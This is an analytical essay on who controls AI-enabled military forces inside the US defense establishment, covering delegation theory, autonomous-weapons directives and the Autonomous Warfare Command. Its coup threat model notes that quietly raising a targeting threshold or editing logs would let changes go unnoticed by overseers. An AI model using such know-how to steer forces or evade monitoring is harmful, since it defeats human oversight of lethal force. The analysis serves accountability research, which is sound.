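# Who would control AI-enabled forces inside a defense establishment

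## What it means to control an AI-enabled force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has switched them on. They also use it in software that analyzes video, radar and intercepted signals and recommends to officers what to strike and with which weapon. The law generally gives command over both to military officers and, above them, civilian ministers or a president. But the officer who gives the order usually did not write the software, does not run the network that carries it, and may have no way to inspect the model that found the target.

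*Formal authority* is the right, under law or regulation, to give an order or approve a use of force. *Effective control* is the practical ability to make a force act, stop it, change how it acts, or see what it is doing. These four abilities often belong to different people. A mechanic who refuses to load a missile can stop one aircraft but cannot make it fly. An engineer who can send a software update might change how a thousand drones behave without being able to launch any of them. A contractor with access to the logs may see more of what a force is doing than the general commanding it.

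US policy already draws some of these distinctions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers stopping and changing the force and, by requiring the government's knowledge, partly covers seeing. The memorandum gives the power to make the force act to the chain of command, defined as the designated succession of individuals who exercise "authority, direction, and control". This definition assumes that whoever has authority also has control, which remains an open question.

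### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This wording follows the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the main US policy on such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends much more on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets than on the weapon's technical sophistication. Some people even class landmines as autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun observe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025).

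The CCW GGE (2025), the group of government experts that discusses these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, provisionally agreed that a weapon can still count as autonomous when an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The US Department of Defense draws a similar line. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one particular formation of tanks and the weapon homes in on it. If the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a general type of target is not a "specific target group". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets that phrase, which might cover a formation that a drone's own vision software identifies.

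A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision, at least formally, to a person. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, but decision-support software can operate in several, so it may shape an attack well before it begins. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may hit the bus, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no harm until a person acts on it. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that a reviewer who relies too heavily on the software can become a passive approver of its recommendations, which would leave little practical difference between the two kinds of system.

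Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only draws up target lists appears to fall outside it. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further. It proposes treating the software that directs drones as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because the software selects the target and the drone only carries out the strike. The proposal rests partly on the paper's forecast that such software will soon select and attack targets without an operator. In the Ukrainian and Russian strikes the paper describes, a commander still makes the decision.

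### The layers underneath

Both kinds of system depend on the same layers, and different people are responsible for each one. The top layer is orders, in which a commander sends a unit to an area and names what it may attack. The next layer is *thresholds*, set values that determine what the system treats as a target or what harm is acceptable, such as a minimum confidence score or a maximum number of expected civilian deaths. Suppose a model scores every vehicle in a province from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a missile launcher, and 40 vehicles score above 0.9 while 200 score above 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the list of candidate targets five times as long without any new order from a commander.

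The models and the rest of the software come next. A model's behavior depends heavily on the examples engineers trained it on, so it is hard to check by reading the code, and a single update can replace the model on every machine that runs it. Models also need live data, including video, maps, the positions of friendly units and lists of protected sites. Sensors, applications, AI models and weapons exchange information through shared software called the *data layer*, which determines which data reaches each screen.

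All of that runs over networks, which people access with credentials such as passwords, cryptographic keys and administrator accounts. Software needs a formal security approval, called an *authority to operate*, to run on a US military network. Whoever can withdraw that approval can take a system out of service without physical access to a weapon. At the most basic level, the force depends on physical maintenance, which requires fuel, batteries, spare parts, ammunition and people to fit them.

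In NSPM-11, the White House described a comparable "AI technology stack" of chips, cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. The list leaves out the general who gives the order and the armorer who maintains the weapons. That is reasonable in a document about AI, but either of them can still decide whether a missile is launched.

### One strike, from sensor to weapon

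The sequence below is hypothetical, but its steps come from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which describes the Palantir-built platform that US forces use to fuse intelligence, find targets and assign weapons to them.

A headquarters is looking for missile launchers along a road. A surveillance drone films a truck, and a vision model gives the truck a score of 0.83. The threshold is 0.80, so a yellow box appears around the truck on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the image against other sources and confirms it. The software then ranks the armed drones in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer with *engagement authority*, the formal authority to approve an attack on a particular target, approves the attack. A crew flies the chosen drone to the truck and fires, and the surveillance drone films the result.

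| Step | Who has formal authority | Who could alter the outcome | Who could block it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone films the road | The commander who assigns its route | Staff who choose where to look; anyone able to tamper with the feed | Ground crew, network administrators, the satellite operator | Analysts, if the picture disappears; perhaps nobody, if someone has doctored it |
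| The model marks the truck | The office that approved the model for use | Engineers who train the model; whoever sets the threshold | Anyone who can withdraw the model or raise the threshold | Analysts, if the mark is wrong; probably nobody, if the mark is missing |
| The analyst confirms the target | The intelligence officer in charge | The analyst; whoever decides what other data the analyst sees | The analyst; an administrator who suspends the account | Colleagues with a separate source |
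| The software ranks the weapons | The operations staff | Engineers who write the ranking rules; units that report fuel and position | A unit that declares its drone unfit to fly | Staff who know the real state of the drones |
| The officer approves the strike | The holder of engagement authority | Advisers who brief the officer; whoever produces the estimate of civilian harm | The officer or a superior | Everyone who hears or reads the order |
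| The drone attacks | The crew, under the officer's order | Engineers who wrote the guidance software; anyone with credentials for the control link | The crew, mechanics, armorers, network administrators | The crew, and people near the truck |
| The staff assess the damage | The intelligence staff | Whoever can edit the video or the logs | Anyone who can cut off the video | Survivors, journalists, later investigators |

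Officers and their staffs hold formal authority at almost every step, but engineers and administrators are often among those who could alter the outcome. The ability to block this strike is the easiest to get. A mechanic, an analyst and a network administrator could each stop it, at least for a while. Fewer people have the more specific access needed to steer it toward a result they choose.

People are least likely to notice a change at the second step. If somebody lowers the threshold to 0.6, yellow boxes will appear around tractors and the analysts will complain. But if the threshold is raised to 0.85, the truck never gets a box, so no one reviews it or has a reason to complain. A person who wanted certain vehicles to pass unseen would therefore raise the threshold.

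With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves an area, a period and a type of target in advance, before anyone knows that the specific target exists. The weapon then attacks when what its sensors detect meets a set threshold, without an analyst checking the target. Some autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense calls operator-supervised, let an operator break off an attack, but the operator needs a working link and enough time to use it.

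### Five candidates for effective control

Field commanders have the oldest claim to control of an AI-enabled force. A decision-support system only produces a list, which has no effect until someone with engagement authority acts on it. As the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* makes clear, humans also remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, so commanders have a reason to make those decisions themselves.

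Central staffs, meaning the ministry and the headquarters in the capital, can decide which systems those commanders get and with what settings. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered oversight of Maven to move to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office responsible for department-wide data and AI systems. The Pentagon is also adding new bodies. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up that command.

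The argument that military engineers would have control is that they can change the software. Some work in *software factories*, units that write, test and continuously update software for the forces. Others work alongside the people who use the tools, as in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that other commands also pair operators with software engineers.

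Contractors often own the code that others depend on. This limits the Pentagon's ability to inspect and control its most sensitive systems, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). In 2025 the Army called a battlefield communications system by Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because the Army could not tell whether unauthorized users had access to applications and data. It has apparently dealt with that problem since. *Vendor lock-in* is harder to deal with. It means depending on one supplier because replacing its product would be too slow, costly or risky, and a customer who cannot leave has little leverage when the supplier refuses a request.

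Supplier states matter most to countries that import their weapons. A force that flies foreign drones over foreign satellite links needs the continued consent of a foreign government, which could tell its companies to withhold spare parts, updates or data. That government might be able to stop the force despite having no formal authority in it.

### Why it matters for a seizure of power

A *faction* is a group within or around a defense establishment that acts together without lawful authority to take control of forces. To use an army of soldiers, a faction needs tank crews, drivers, signalers and junior officers to follow its orders or at least stay out of the way, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. Drones have not removed the need for this cooperation so far. CSIS counts three to six people typically needed for one small drone to hit one target in the Ukraine war, including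 a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous strikes would need 3,000 to 6,000 willing people.

Software could reduce the number of people a force needs. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, roughly 20 people using Maven in XVIII Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a famously efficient Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. That hundredfold reduction applies only to the people who find targets and assign weapons, not to the crews, mechanics and loaders.

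The fear of an AI-enabled coup extends this trend. If one layer of software directs thousands of weapons, a few people with the right credentials might be able to do what used to require the obedience of thousands. Much depends on how the four abilities are distributed. If one small group can issue orders, send out updates and read the logs, nobody may be in a position to refuse. If separate offices hold those powers, and mechanics still have to fit every battery, a faction would still have to persuade people. A faction with some troops of its own might need only to stop the forces loyal to the government, which takes less access than commanding them.

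Protecting an AI-enabled force from outsiders does not settle who controls it from within. The ban in NSPM-11 applies to companies and adversaries, not to a group of officials with valid accounts. CSIS wants the military to own the software that directs its drones, partly to insulate the military from the decisions of companies' chief executives. That would remove a company's veto, but it would also give more power to whichever office runs the software and leave one fewer outsider able to notice what that office does or refuse to go along with it.

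Working out who holds which ability is hard because each kind of evidence covers only some of the layers. Laws, directives and command charts establish who may give an order but seldom show who has the administrator's password. Contracts and security reviews are better on code, networks and maintenance, but they describe peacetime arrangements. Litigation between a government and a supplier can force both sides to state what each can do to a model, though only for the model in dispute. Wartime reporting gives the most direct evidence about thresholds and the people reviewing targets, but it often relies on anonymous sources. When a supplier cuts off weapons, networks or data, outsiders learn that it could stop a force but little about the other three abilities. Experiments measure how people respond to machine recommendations, usually in calmer conditions than a war. Theories of delegation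 offer predictions, and there is a long record of attempts to keep one or two people from using nuclear weapons on their own, but neither the theories nor the nuclear safeguards were developed for software that engineers can rewrite every week.

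## What theories of delegation and command predict

Economists have long studied the gap between formal authority and effective control. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, directors often defer to executives, and executives may approve whatever the divisions below them propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this gap mathematically and shows when effective control, which it calls "real authority", passes from a superior to a subordinate who has no right to decide.

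### A superior without time to check

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are bad enough that choosing at random would be a mistake. Each makes an effort to learn the projects' payoffs. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

A superior who succeeds picks the project they like best, whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior approves the subordinate's favorite, because it is probably better than doing nothing. If both fail, nothing happens. So the superior decides in practice with probability E, and the subordinate with probability (1 − E)e.

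Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 targets recommended by a source that knows enough about a target 90% of the time (e = 0.9). With several minutes per target, the officer might learn enough to judge 60% of them independently. With a few seconds per target, that share might fall to 5%. These numbers are illustrative.

| Who decides in practice | Minutes to review (E = 0.6) | Seconds to review (E = 0.05) |
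|---|---|---|
| The officer | 600 | 50 |
| The subordinate | 360 | 855 |
| Nobody, so no attack | 40 | 95 |

The officer has the same formal authority in both columns. How much the difference between the columns matters depends on how often the officer and the recommender would have made the same choice, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence (α). If α is 0.95, the officer approves about 18 recommendations in the first column and about 43 in the second that they would have decided differently with full information.

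Better recommendations also give the officer less reason to check. In the model, the benefit of a slightly higher E is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.95, improving the subordinate from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9 cuts that benefit by more than 70%. Similarly, Athey, Bryan and Gans find in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organization that needs its people to keep making an effort may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) described the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel". An army is unlikely to buy worse targeting software on purpose, so it would need some other way to keep its reviewers alert.

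In a separate analysis of urgency, Aghion and Tirole suppose that the superior starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and that any delay causes some loss. The less time there is to act, the more cursory the investigation, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough approves without investigating. A strike on a missile launcher that is about to drive away is an example of such an urgent decision. A superior with many proposals to review also gives each one less attention.

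Still, an uninformed superior has some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules out the worst option. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence, which might be possible with video of an empty road but not with a confidence score of 0.83. The superior also keeps approving proposals only as long as they seem good on average. A faction that wanted to steer a force through its recommendations would therefore have to make mostly good ones.

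Theories of delegation and command predict that officers will overrule software's recommendations less often as they have more of them to review and less time for each, and that the results will increasingly reflect the choices of whoever shapes the recommendations. A low rate of overruling would not by itself confirm this, because the officers may simply agree with the software. A better test is to change the recommendation and see whether the officer's decision changes with it.

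### Who the subordinate is when software makes the proposal

Aghion and Tirole's subordinate may want a better career or an easier job, but software that marks trucks has no such interests. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the vocabulary of delegation applies cleanly to AI agents, but the assumption that the agent has its own interests is harder to transfer. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats biased training data, specification errors and badly defined objectives as a substitute for divergent interests. On that view, α can fall below 1 without anybody intending it. For example, a vision model trained mostly on desert footage might pick out the wrong trucks in a forest.

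When an officer approves a software recommendation without checking it, effective control passes to whichever engineers, staff officers or contractors could have changed the software, and these people have their own interests. They made their choices weeks earlier, without knowing about the specific vehicle, so they control which kinds of vehicles the force attacks but not which one it attacks on a given day.

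Relying on a shared model can reduce the number of people who hold effective control. If 100 officers each rely on a different human assistant, a faction that wants to steer their decisions has to recruit most of the assistants, but if all 100 rely on the same model, it may need only the few people who can alter that model. The formula gives the same (1 − E)e for each officer in both cases, so it leaves out how many people the faction must recruit, which is the difference that matters most for a seizure of power.

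The model also makes two assumptions that favor the software. First, it assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas a vision model may give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data. Some of the 95 cases in the table where nobody attacks could then become attacks ordered without good reason. Second, it assumes that the superior investigates independently of the subordinate. But AI systems also filter the information that reaches commanders and shape the options they see, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. An officer who checks a recommendation using data from the same system may repeat its mistake.

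It isn't clear how many recommendations one person can handle before this happens. The slides for *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) apply the idea of real authority to machines. If people's judgment gets worse as they monitor more situations, human oversight at some point gives way to "machine authority". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that an expert can reliably oversee as an open research question.

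### Monitoring and punishment

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applies similar reasoning to the relationship between elected civilians and the military. The civilians are the principal, who delegates, and the military is the agent. An officer who does what the civilians want is "working", and one who pursues the military's own preferences instead is "shirking". A general who puts in long hours can still shirk, for example by drawing up the options so that only one looks feasible. In Feaver's account, officers weigh the chance that civilians will catch and punish them when deciding whether to obey.

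In simplified form, an officer benefits from shirking when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery times the chance of punishment after discovery times the severity of the punishment. Suppose the gain is 1, the severity is 10, and civilians punish 30% of the cases they discover. If they discover half of all cases, the expected penalty is 1.5 and the officer obeys. If someone can edit the logs so that civilians discover only a tenth of cases, the expected penalty falls to 0.3 and the officer benefits from shirking.

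In Feaver's theory, officers shirk because their preferences differ from those of civilians and because checking on them is hard. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes it, civilians monitor less intrusively when monitoring is harder. But some disobedience may be less calculated. *Principled Agents* (2017) amends the theory to include each armed service's culture, which affects how officers read ambiguous policy.

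Punishment isn't reliable either. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two clear cases of insubordination. Douglas MacArthur was insubordinate during the Korean War, and Harry Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell successfully resisted Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but he stayed in office until retirement.

AI platforms could make monitoring much easier, since they can record every recommendation and every approval. This should shift control from officers to ministers, provided that ministers have staff who can read the records and aren't under the officers' command. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected officers to respond to better monitoring by bargaining harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis. Delegation theory predicts that civilian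 limits on AI-enabled forces will hold where outsiders can see the settings and punish changes, and will otherwise drift toward the preferences of the people running the system. If operators keep to the limits even when nobody is monitoring them, professional norms matter more than Feaver's theory allows.

Feaver doubts that the theory applies where coups are a real danger and soldiers are not accustomed to civilian rule. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, argues that the theory is useful even there. Feaver's doubts seem justified for the faction itself, which plans to remove the people who would punish it. The theory still applies to everyone the faction needs, because they have to guess who will soon be able to punish them.

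Shirking can also protect a constitution, because an officer who stalls over an unlawful order makes it harder to carry out. AI agents may offer less of this protection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that a tendency to please and follow instructions could make them reluctant to challenge or reject a request.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that military AI makes people more important. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape on a video is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Data and judgment complement prediction, so they become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay had set out the consequences for organizations in *Artificial Intelligence in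 War* (2020).

Choosing the threshold at which an autonomous weapon attacks requires a judgment about how bad a mistaken strike is relative to the value of a correct one. Suppose the weapon gives each vehicle a score p that accurately states the probability that it is a launcher. Let V be the value of destroying a launcher and C the loss from hitting a harmless truck. An attack is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p exceeds C/(V + C). A threshold of 0.80 therefore treats a mistaken strike as four times as bad as a correct strike is good, and a threshold of 0.90 treats it as nine times as bad. An engineer who picks 0.80 because it reduces false alarms in testing has made this judgment, perhaps without noticing.

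Someone other than the field commander may exercise the judgment that becomes more valuable. If someone can specify in advance what to do in each case, a single judgment can govern thousands of decisions, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to encourage organizations to concentrate judgment at the top. They suggest, for example, that the developer of a medical AI could specify the treatment for a clear diagnosis, leaving the doctor little to decide. If cases vary too much for that, people throughout the organization have to judge each prediction as it comes. Goldfarb and Lindsay think war is mostly like this, with unreliable data and contested aims, so they expect even junior staff to need more political sense and more technical skill. Lindsay still held this view in *The More Dismal Science* (2024).

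Goldfarb and Lindsay make a good case that armies need more judgment, but a weaker one that armies will get it. A headquarters in a hurry can apply a crude rule to a situation that calls for careful thought, and it may be officially encouraged to settle more in advance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* recommends building legal and policy limits into model objectives and escalation thresholds instead of relying on occasional outside review. That might well make the limits more consistent, but it would also give more power to the people who write them into the software. In a discussion of Goldfarb and Lindsay's article, the website OODA Loop notes that military hierarchies could change depending on who designs and cleans the data systems.

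This theory predicts that central staffs or developers will control whatever they can reduce to a number, while local officers and analysts will control the ambiguous cases. There would be strong evidence against it if local staff set the numerical limits themselves, or if ambiguous cases were processed without anyone judging them.

### Whether information technology centralizes command

A general who can watch a drone's video can also tell its crew what to do. War on the Rocks describes American forces moving toward ever more centralized command, despite efforts to establish "mission command", in which commanders state the aim and let subordinates choose how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns of micromanagement but says the degree of centralization should vary with the mission.

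Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, found plenty of movement away from centralization. Between 1991 and 2003, official systems for planning American air missions struggled, while tools that users had developed themselves did well. One of them, FalconView, became a successful Air Force software package. Centralization had worked for the Royal Air Force in 1940, when it had a well-defined problem and had been given years to prepare. In Iraq, by contrast, a special operations unit's settled habits and information systems hid how badly it misunderstood local tribal politics.

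Lindsay expects forces to alternate between standard procedures and improvisation. Stephen Biddle explains the cycle in Grauer, Biddle and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-9* (2021). Standard procedures work until the enemy adapts, and units then improvise. When the improvisation causes trouble, headquarters standardizes again. American drone campaigns followed a similar path. Informal coordination led to tragic errors, the Obama administration added layers of oversight, and the Trump administration removed some of them, which inadvertently increased civilian casualties. Biddle and another reviewer questioned how Lindsay chose the cases, and Lindsay presents the theory as a conjecture. A theory of cycles can also fit almost any history unless it correctly predicts the order of events. For AI, the theory would predict local changes to software first, then visible failures, then central control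 over who may make changes.

In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) expects human commanders to remain, but with civilian technologists working inside their headquarters as part of a "military-tech complex". King drew on 126 people in the US, Britain and Israel, according to a review by Alnajar. The review also sees a tension between King's claim that AI only assists people and the book's evidence from Gaza, where software greatly increased the number of targets. If King is right, company employees should be changing tools during operations, not just delivering them beforehand. Their presence alone wouldn't show that they control anything, since an officer may direct every change.

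Control can become more centralized and more dispersed at the same time. A ministry might set the acceptable number of civilian deaths for a whole war while a sergeant who can code changes which targets appear first on a map.

### Contractors and software updates

None of these theories adequately explains the role of the company that owns the code. Aghion and Tirole note that owning an asset gives the owner the right to decide how others use it. But their basic model gives formal authority over a decision to one party, whereas an officer may have authority over an attack while a company has authority over the software needed to carry it out. Feaver's theory concerns civilians and soldiers. A minister can dismiss a general, but the usual way to punish a company is to stop buying from it, and vendor lock-in makes that expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* adds that delegation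 becomes harder to revoke once AI has replaced human expertise. King does put companies at the center, but influence inside a headquarters is different from the ability to shut off a system.

Software updates are a bigger gap. A superior usually learns over time how far to trust a subordinate, and that trust is useful because the subordinate remains much the same person. With software, that trust may no longer be justified after an update. Suppose a new version is overconfident, so that only 60% of the vehicles it scores at 0.80 are launchers. The commander hasn't changed the order or the 0.80 threshold, but at that score the weapon now attacks as if a mistaken strike were only one and a half times as bad as a correct strike is good, down from four times. If one office writes the update, approves it and keeps the test results, nobody else may notice the change until the strikes look wrong.

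## What laws, directives and command charts say

Written rules are the first factor in whether one office may write an update, approve it and keep the test results. US rules cover orders in detail. Under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander of each combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters that controls forces from several services, either in one region (Central Command covers the Middle East) or for one function (Cyber Command).

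The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, is outside this chain. The president may send orders through the chairman, but the law forbids the chairman to exercise military command. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments are also outside the chain. They recruit, train and equip forces, then assign them to combatant commanders, who use them. So the people who buy and maintain a weapon's software usually don't work for the people who order its use. For example, a general at Central Command can order a strike by a drone whose code belongs to an Air Force program office or its contractor.

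NSPM-11 leaves the statutory chain of command in place but defines the chain more loosely. The statute names offices, whereas the memorandum refers to a "properly designated" succession of individuals without specifying who designates them. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The White House also requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that their internal behavior can be shaped, and "controllable", meaning that they can be monitored and corrected. Together these properties come close to the abilities to change a force, see what it is doing and stop it. But the memorandum treats them as properties of the software and doesn't assign them to any official, so a system could be fully steerable while the wrong person is steering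 it.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 governs whether an autonomous weapon reaches a combatant commander. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Brennan Center, broader human input into where and how a weapon operates may satisfy this standard, even if nobody approves the individual target.

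Most new autonomous weapons need two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it.

In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver, and the deputy's signature can then replace all the others. Congress has since passed a law requiring the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It may arrive when the weapon is already in use, so the law doesn't help Congress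 stop a waiver.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of operator-supervised defenses, such as a system that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A combatant commander who wants to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption needs the senior officials' approval first.

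It isn't clear how often the Pentagon has used this procedure. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no system had yet needed the senior review, either because no proposed weapon had met the criteria or because the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it had applied the directive. There is little public evidence that the officials who may block an autonomous weapon under the directive have done so.

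The rules on software changes are looser than the rules on new weapons. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't name anyone to decide whether a difference is substantial. The service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and a working group of officials from across the department advises the service on request. So the service is probably the first to judge whether its own update is big enough to need outside approval.

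Smaller changes still require testing to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. The Department of Defense requires rigorous testing of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that incorporates AI, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far when it says the directive doesn't cover testing protocols for AI. Oversight of that testing is the weaker point, because the directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff the Pentagon has cut by half, according to the Brennan Center.

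The department can rewrite the 2023 directive without a vote in Congress, since a deputy secretary signed it. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of June 5, 2026, or by September 3, and annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that a hasty revision could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents to get American forces expelled from allied bases (Gallego, 2026). In July, Just Security was still discussing the update as work to come. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would write a mandatory review process for autonomous weapons into law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

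### How the Autonomous Warfare Command came about

While the directive awaited revision, Hegseth was reorganizing the offices that would buy and use the weapons. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 to find and test technology. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the department requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much. The Pentagon's acting comptroller expected the military services to carry out many of the programs.

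In April 2026, Southern Command, which covers Latin America south of Mexico, announced its own autonomous warfare command. A week later Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. That is a joint headquarters inside an existing combatant command, so its leader would have answered to another commander rather than directly to the secretary.

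The Senate Armed Services Committee went further, voting 18–9 on June 11 for a defense bill that would permit, but not require, a full Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* described a command that would be led by a four-star officer and have limited authority to buy directly from the market. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reported that it would also have special testing authorities. In Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), a committee staffer said members thought war was changing so fast that "we need some measure of centralization". The staffer expected the services to take over preparing drone forces "sometime in the future", so the committee may have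 meant the centralization to be temporary.

Hegseth centralized purchasing before Congress had acted. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that a memo from the secretary created a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A portfolio manager oversees a group of related procurement programs, and "direct reporting" indicates that this one has fewer layers between it and the department's leadership than an ordinary program office. The manager handles acquisition and has no authority to order a strike.

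Hegseth announced the command on September 30 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. He called it a "four-star combatant command with service-like authorities" (Xinhua, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each military department would create new career specialties for the people who operate autonomous systems. Two weeks later, Hegseth added that each service would set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A component command is the part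 of a combatant command that one service supplies. Its members take operational orders from the combatant commander but usually depend on their own service for training, equipment and promotion.

A team called Project Agincourt is building the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs who previously led development of unmanned systems for a special operations unit. Both report directly to Hegseth rather than through the under secretaries who approve autonomous weapons, the service secretaries who run most drone programs or the existing combatant commanders.

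On November 30, West and Strasiser sent a one-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies. Vincent obtained it. The memo set four deadlines:

| Date | What Project Agincourt is to do |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the proposed acquisition and service-like authorities |
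| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Bring the command to initial operational capability |

If Congress does not legislate, the memo adds, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### Command, acquisition or both

How much that clause allows depends on which authorities the secretary already has. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command requires authorization in law. But Title 10 already lets the president, acting through the secretary, establish combatant commands, and Trump used this power to bring back Space Command in 2019. New legislation probably matters more for the service-like authorities. The Pentagon hasn't defined these in detail, but Special Operations Command is a precedent. It prepares its own budget and buys equipment specific to special operations because Congress gave it those powers.

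Title 10 also lets the secretary exercise most of the office's powers through any people or organizations he chooses in the department. Hegseth could therefore give the new headquarters a good deal of control over drone programs without a vote in Congress. But he can't delegate a power that the law reserves for someone else, or spend money that Congress hasn't provided. The command's start-up funds are supposed to come from a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass, as Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

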